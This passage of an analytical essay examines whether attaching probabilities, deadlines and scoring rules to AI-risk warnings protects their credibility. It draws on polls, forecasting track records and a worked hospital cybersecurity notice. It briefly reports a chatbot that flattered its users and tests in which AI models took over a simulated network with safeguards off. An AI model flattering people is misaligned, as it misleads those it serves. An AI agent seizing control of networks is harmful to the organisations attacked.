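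Rising concern could hide a cry-wolf effect. The July break-in and the spread of AI at work may have alarmed people directly, raising overall concern even as each new warning from a laboratory persuaded fewer of them. To separate the two effects, pollsters would have to question the same people before and after a particular warning, and again once it was clear whether the predicted harm had occurred. They would also need to ask about the source, since someone may trust a government institute but dismiss an AI company that makes the same claim.

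Compliance is even harder to measure, because most AI warnings include no instructions for the public. A family can respond to a tornado warning by going to the basement, but the 2023 letters were addressed to laboratories and governments, and ordinary people could do little in response except support a policy or a politician. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, so a person might believe every warning and still see no useful way to act.

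Fatigue may matter most among the few hundred officials, executives and legislators who can act on AI warnings. They hear far more of them than the public does, and a national poll would barely include them. Roose's remark and the admission on Astral Codex Ten suggest that some well-informed people discount repeated alarms. No published study appears to have tracked how such people respond to a series of AI warnings. Caviola and colleagues' survey of AI researchers measured only their fear of being criticized for giving a warning.

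## Whether probabilities would protect AI warnings

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests this remedy directly by giving some people unqualified warnings about an AI danger and others a probability, then measuring trust each time the danger fails to appear. The case for putting probabilities on AI warnings therefore rests on analogy, mostly with warnings about ice, snow and tornadoes.

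The closest experiments concern labels on chatbots. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. Labels disclosing this tendency lowered trust in the chatbot by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and had little effect on how much its advice influenced people. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compares a generic disclaimer with fuller explanations of what can go wrong when people ask chatbots about their health. Both experiments measure trust in the AI, whereas the cry-wolf effect is a loss of trust in whoever gives the warning. A label also doesn't predict an event, so it can't turn out to be a false alarm.

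Premise 2, that a non-event counts less against a stated probability, applies most easily to AI because the arithmetic is the same for cyberattacks as for floods. Premise 1 is unsettled for AI, since American polls show rising concern but nobody has tracked how people respond to successive warnings. The other two premises, on decisions and calibration, depend on conditions that were present in the weather experiments but are mostly missing for AI warnings.

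### Weather experiments and AI warnings compared

| Condition | Salting and snow experiments | AI warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Immediate, over 60 to 130 trials | After months or decades, or never |
| Stated probabilities | Matched to outcomes in most experiments | Often too low for capabilities, impossible to check for extinction |
| Similar past cases | Plenty | No agreed set |
| Costs of acting and of not acting | Known to everyone | Disputed, and different for each person |
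| Expert opinion | One forecast | Wide disagreement |
| Source | No stake in the outcome | Often a company, campaign or government with a stake |

People don't wait for a warning's deadline before judging it, and Roose's remark suggests that some count every harmless product launch as a failed warning. So slow feedback may not weaken the cry-wolf effect, even though few warnings have had time to fail. Someone who gives a date and a probability with a warning can at least answer clearly when accused of a false alarm.

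The lack of similar past cases is a more serious problem. Someone estimating the chance that AI destroys humanity could look at past technologies, past predictions of doom, or past encounters between more and less capable species, and would get a very different answer from each.

Experts disagree widely as a result. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of experts about AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Students in the salting game never had to choose between two forecasters, but a member of the public who hears several figures for the same AI risk has to decide whom to believe before any figure is useful.

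Suppose an AI company puts a 10% chance on some danger from its next model. One critic can say that the company inflated the figure to advertise the model's power, and another that it lowered the figure to keep selling. The experiments by Joslyn's group measured performance-based trust in forecasts that nobody stood to gain from, so they give no reason to think that stating a percentage would satisfy either critic. An outside body that sets the question and judges the outcome would probably do more than a percentage to build relational trust, which depends on motives.

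### Forecasts of AI capabilities

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do within a year or two most resemble weather forecasts, because they usually specify a test and a date. Enough of those dates have now passed to give the forecasts a track record.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers from its 2022 tournament. The participants were experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people surveyed by the AI Digest, which recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. The table adds results from LEAP and two studies of biological risk.

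| Forecast | Forecasters' figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench, a hacking test, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
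| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | After 2030 (most participants) | Happened by April 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics | 60% by 2040 | OpenAI published an AI solution with a computer-checked proof in September 2026 |
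| Novices who complete three laboratory tasks with AI help, mid-2025 | 27% | 5% |

The virology result comes from *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, and the task-length forecast comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both by the Forecasting Research Institute. Task length is the time a human expert would need to complete the task.

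Most of the errors were forecasts that AI would arrive later than it did. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. OpenAI published its computer-checked solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, about 28 years before that date.

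The Millennium Prize result does not refute the LEAP experts' 60%. Spread evenly over the 15 years to 2040, that chance would be about 6% a year, and things with a 6% chance do happen. But the number of surprises on the same side suggests a bias. People who followed AI closely did better on some questions, including FrontierMath. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists predicted. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026.

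This evidence therefore counts against premise 4, but the errors were closer to misses than to false alarms. A government that relied on the virology forecast would have planned for the 2030s and been at least five years late. The forecasters may also have kept more credibility than they deserved. If low numbers protect credibility after a surprise better than the word "unlikely" does, as Jenkins and colleagues found, stating probabilities would have protected forecasters who repeatedly made the same mistake, which is the danger premise 4 is meant to exclude.

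The laboratory result is the main exception. A non-profit called Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models, and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 6.6% succeeded without AI and 5.2% with it. That is about five people without AI and four with it, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The result is still evidence against the virologists' median forecast, which was that 40% of the AI group would succeed.

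Forecasters had erred the other way on a closely related question. Participants in the AI Digest survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did. A model could qualify as "high" by giving meaningfully better help to people with basic training. A warning that AI would soon help novices make biological weapons would therefore have looked correct judged by OpenAI's rating and wrong judged by Active Site's trial. The results may differ partly because the trial used models from the summer of 2025, but a company's rating and a laboratory trial also measure different things.

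### Forecasts of incidents

Forecasts of AI incidents are harder to score than forecasts of capabilities, and fewer have come due. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) asked whether a major cyberattack would make important use of language models before 2025. The 132 forecasters put the chance at 0.4%, and no such attack happened. The forecast was good but easy, since anyone who gives dramatic events a near-zero chance will be right in most years. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about improbable events that did not occur.

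Forecasts of AI disasters will be a harder test of whether stated probabilities protect warnings. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts also thought that such an event had a 50% chance of coming by 2035 if it came at all, which implies a chance of about 31% by then.

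At one point, Metaculus forecasters gave a 40% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 1,000 people or do at least $200 billion of damage before 2032. This event is more severe than the one in the other forecast and has an earlier deadline, so it cannot be more likely, and the two figures can hardly both be right. Someone who saw only one of them would have no way of knowing this.

The rule for deciding whether a forecast came true can matter as much as the probability. The LEAP experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released them, though most newspaper readers would have said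 the forecast had come true. In the AI Digest survey, one question was left without an answer because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks.

Without these rulings, the source of a warning could decide afterwards what it had meant. A source that publishes its rule in advance will sometimes have to record that the event did not happen, even when the warning seems to have come true, and its audience can see that it followed the rule.

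### Estimates of catastrophe

Forecasters have no track record on one-off catastrophes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this point about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Nobody can score forecasts of when it will arrive until it does, and a forecaster who is well calibrated on next year's test scores may be badly calibrated on vague questions about distant decades. Both problems are worse for forecasts of extinction.

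Short-term accuracy has not helped settle whether the worried experts or the calmer superforecasters are right about the long term either. The Forecasting Research Institute grouped its 2022 participants by their accuracy on questions that had already resolved and compared their estimates of existential risk. The correlations were all close to zero.

The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people from opposite sides of the dispute for *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The two groups then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. This is a sensible substitute for waiting until 2100, because it commits people in advance to treating certain events as evidence.

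People may not honour such commitments. In the biosecurity study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. AI had already matched that team by the time the study came out. Yet Parry and colleagues' panel, which began work later, again gave a median of 0.3% for a similar disaster in 2028. The panels consisted of different people and used slightly different definitions, so the experts didn't necessarily contradict themselves. But the second estimate would have puzzled an official who had read the first study and expected a fivefold rise.

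Stating a probability protects a catastrophe estimate very well from being discredited when nothing happens, perhaps too well. If AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median LEAP expert expects a 10% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.14% a year. If the estimate were right, there would be a 98.6% chance of ten years passing without such a catastrophe, so ten quiet years would be almost no evidence about whether it is right.

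Critics can fairly object that a low probability with no deadline can never be shown wrong. The usual reply is to add a deadline, by which the predicted event has either happened or not, and a scoring rule, which measures the source's accuracy over many such forecasts.

The most common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and averages the results, so lower scores are better. It rewards both calibration and resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to events that occur than to events that don't, according to the instructions to language models in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025). In the AI Digest survey, the median forecasts for three increases in OpenAI's risk ratings were 60%, 30% and 65%. All three increases happened, so the forecasts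 score 0.26 on average, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show that the participants are poor forecasters, but the calculation shows how a source that gives probabilities can still score badly.

The reply works well for forecasts of AI capabilities and incidents. For extinction, it works only indirectly, through the same source's forecasts of nearer events. A deadline of 2100 is too late for people who must decide now whom to trust, and humanity's survival until then would still be only weak evidence against a 10% forecast of extinction.

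### The dispute over hedging

People who warn about AI disagree about how much doubt to show in public. Those who favour hedging expect some warnings to fail whatever happens and opponents to exploit each failure. They would therefore emphasise uncertainty about dates and present precautions as insurance against possible harm. Caviola and colleagues found that people blamed a warner less when the event did not happen if the warning had stated a likelihood, which supports the case for hedging.

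The other side replies that hedged language does not move governments. On this view, voters and ministers mostly don't punish overconfidence the way specialists do, and a confident claim about jobs or growth will sway them more than a cautious one about a 10% chance. Some people also take "only 10%" to mean they can carry on, even when the outcome is extinction. The weather experiments give this worry some support, since students who saw low percentages often failed to protect themselves when they should have.

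People other than specialists probably mind failed predictions too. Some residents of Carnation stopped leaving when the siren sounded, and The Guardian ran a headline for general readers about a delayed timeline for the destruction of humanity. On the other hand, campaigners against nuclear war have kept an audience since the 1960s without a nuclear war. A movement can therefore survive for decades without the event it warns about, but nobody has counted how many other movements did not survive.

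Some of the dispute comes from differences in belief, which a rule about wording can't settle. Stating a probability restrains only campaigners who would otherwise exaggerate, such as one who thinks catastrophe is 10% likely but announces that it will happen, and who will probably be caught out. A campaigner who thinks it is 90% likely can say so without hedging, and has no reason to sound calm.

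How much people should protect their credibility also depends on when they expect to need it. Someone who expects to be giving warnings in 2045 has to protect it, but someone who expects the decisive moment within two or three years may reasonably risk all of it now. If that person is wrong about the timing, everyone else who warns about AI would lose some credibility too, because audiences don't judge each source separately.

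The best compromise is to give firm advice about what to do while admitting that the event is uncertain. Nobody would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing, and an adviser can say "don't board" without pretending that the crash is certain. This argument rests more on good sense than on evidence. In LeClerc's salting game, most students who saw a low percentage with clear advice to salt still declined, and nobody has tested whether explaining the stakes of an AI risk would make people more likely to follow the advice.

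### Rewriting a "high risk" notice

Suppose a government institute sends a hospital group this notice: "Advanced AI models now pose a high risk to hospital networks. Please remain vigilant." The group can't tell what might happen, when, how likely it is or what to do, and nobody will be able to check later whether the notice was right. The invented version below adds these details.

| Part | Wording |
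|---|---|
| Event | An intruder using an AI agent gains administrator control of your network |
| Deadline | Between 1 January and 31 December 2027 |
| Probability | 10% |
| Reason | In tests in 2026, two AI models took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, though with their safeguards off and nobody defending it |
| Action | By 31 March 2027, make offline copies of patient records and practise working from them. We estimate that this is worthwhile at any probability above 2% |
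| Deciding the outcome | The national cybersecurity agency will investigate any takeover and publish a ruling by 31 March 2028. It counts if the evidence shows that an AI agent carried out at least one step. If the evidence is unclear, the agency will list the notice as undecided |

The 2% comes from the cost-loss rule, which divides the cost of copying the records and practising ($200,000) by the loss this would prevent in a takeover ($10 million). At a 10% chance of a takeover, the average loss from doing nothing is $1 million, so the precaution is clearly worth its price. A group with higher costs could apply the rule to its own figures. The 10% is the chance that this particular group suffers a takeover, which is what its managers need to know. A 10% chance that some hospital somewhere suffers one would be much less alarming.

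Offline copies limit the damage from a takeover but don't make one less likely, so the institute can score its forecast fairly even if every hospital follows the advice. If it had defined the event as an interruption to patient care, successful precautions would have made the warning look false, as happened with the millennium bug.

Investigators will often struggle to prove that an intruder used AI, so a source could hide its failures by calling every awkward case unclear. The last line of the notice guards against this, because publishing the number of undecided notices would make the practice visible. The rewritten notice still doesn't guarantee that 10% is right. In the first year that figure would be little more than a careful judgement, and it would take many notices to show how good the institute's judgement is.

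### Scoring 30 warnings

Suppose that the institute issues 30 notices, each at 10%, about dangers that have nothing to do with one another. If its probabilities are right, it should expect three events. The chance that none occurs is:

**0.9³⁰ = 0.042, or about 4%**

If 30 independent notices each correctly state a 10% chance, the probability of between one and five events is 88%, and the probability of seven or more is about 3%. A record with no events would be good reason to suspect that the true chance was lower than 10%. Such a record would be 55% likely if the true chance were 2%, about 13 times as likely as if it were 10%. Thirty notices are too few to reliably distinguish 10% from 7%, because a true chance of 7% would still produce no events about 11% of the time.

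The Brier score is less sensitive. With exactly three events, a source that said 10% every time would score 0.09, and one that said 0% every time would score 0.10. A source that exaggerated the risk and said 30% would do worse than either, at 0.13. Because the score penalizes exaggerating rare events more than understating them, the institute should also publish the simple count of events.

AI warnings seldom meet the condition that the dangers be unrelated. A sudden improvement in models could make break-ins, fraud and accidents with autonomous agents more likely in the same year. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI advances unusually fast during the year all 30 notices cover. In a fast year each event has a 42% chance, and in an ordinary year only 2%. Each event's overall chance is still 10%, so every notice is correct when the institute issues it. But the chance that no events occur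 rises from 4% to 44%. In a fast year, about 13 events would occur, and the institute would seem to have badly underestimated the danger.

Something like this has already happened to forecasts of AI capabilities. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave four AI results that later occurred chances of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the four questions had been independent, the chance of all four results would have been about three in 100,000, which would be strong evidence against the forecasts. But the questions all depended partly on how fast AI would improve, so a single mistake about its pace could have produced all four surprises. For the same reason, if 30 AI warnings in one year were followed by no event, that would discredit their source much less than 30 such warnings about unrelated things.

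The institute could spread its notices over more years, though that takes time. It could also state two probabilities, 42% if AI advances fast and 2% if it doesn't, and score itself on the one that applied. LEAP already asks for forecasts under slow and rapid progress, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even the slow scenario is more ambitious than some optimists expect, partly because of what it assumes about household robots. If actual progress were slower than that scenario, it would be unclear which forecast to score. The institute would need to define a fast year as precisely as it defined a network takeover, for instance by a score on a test it chose before the year began.
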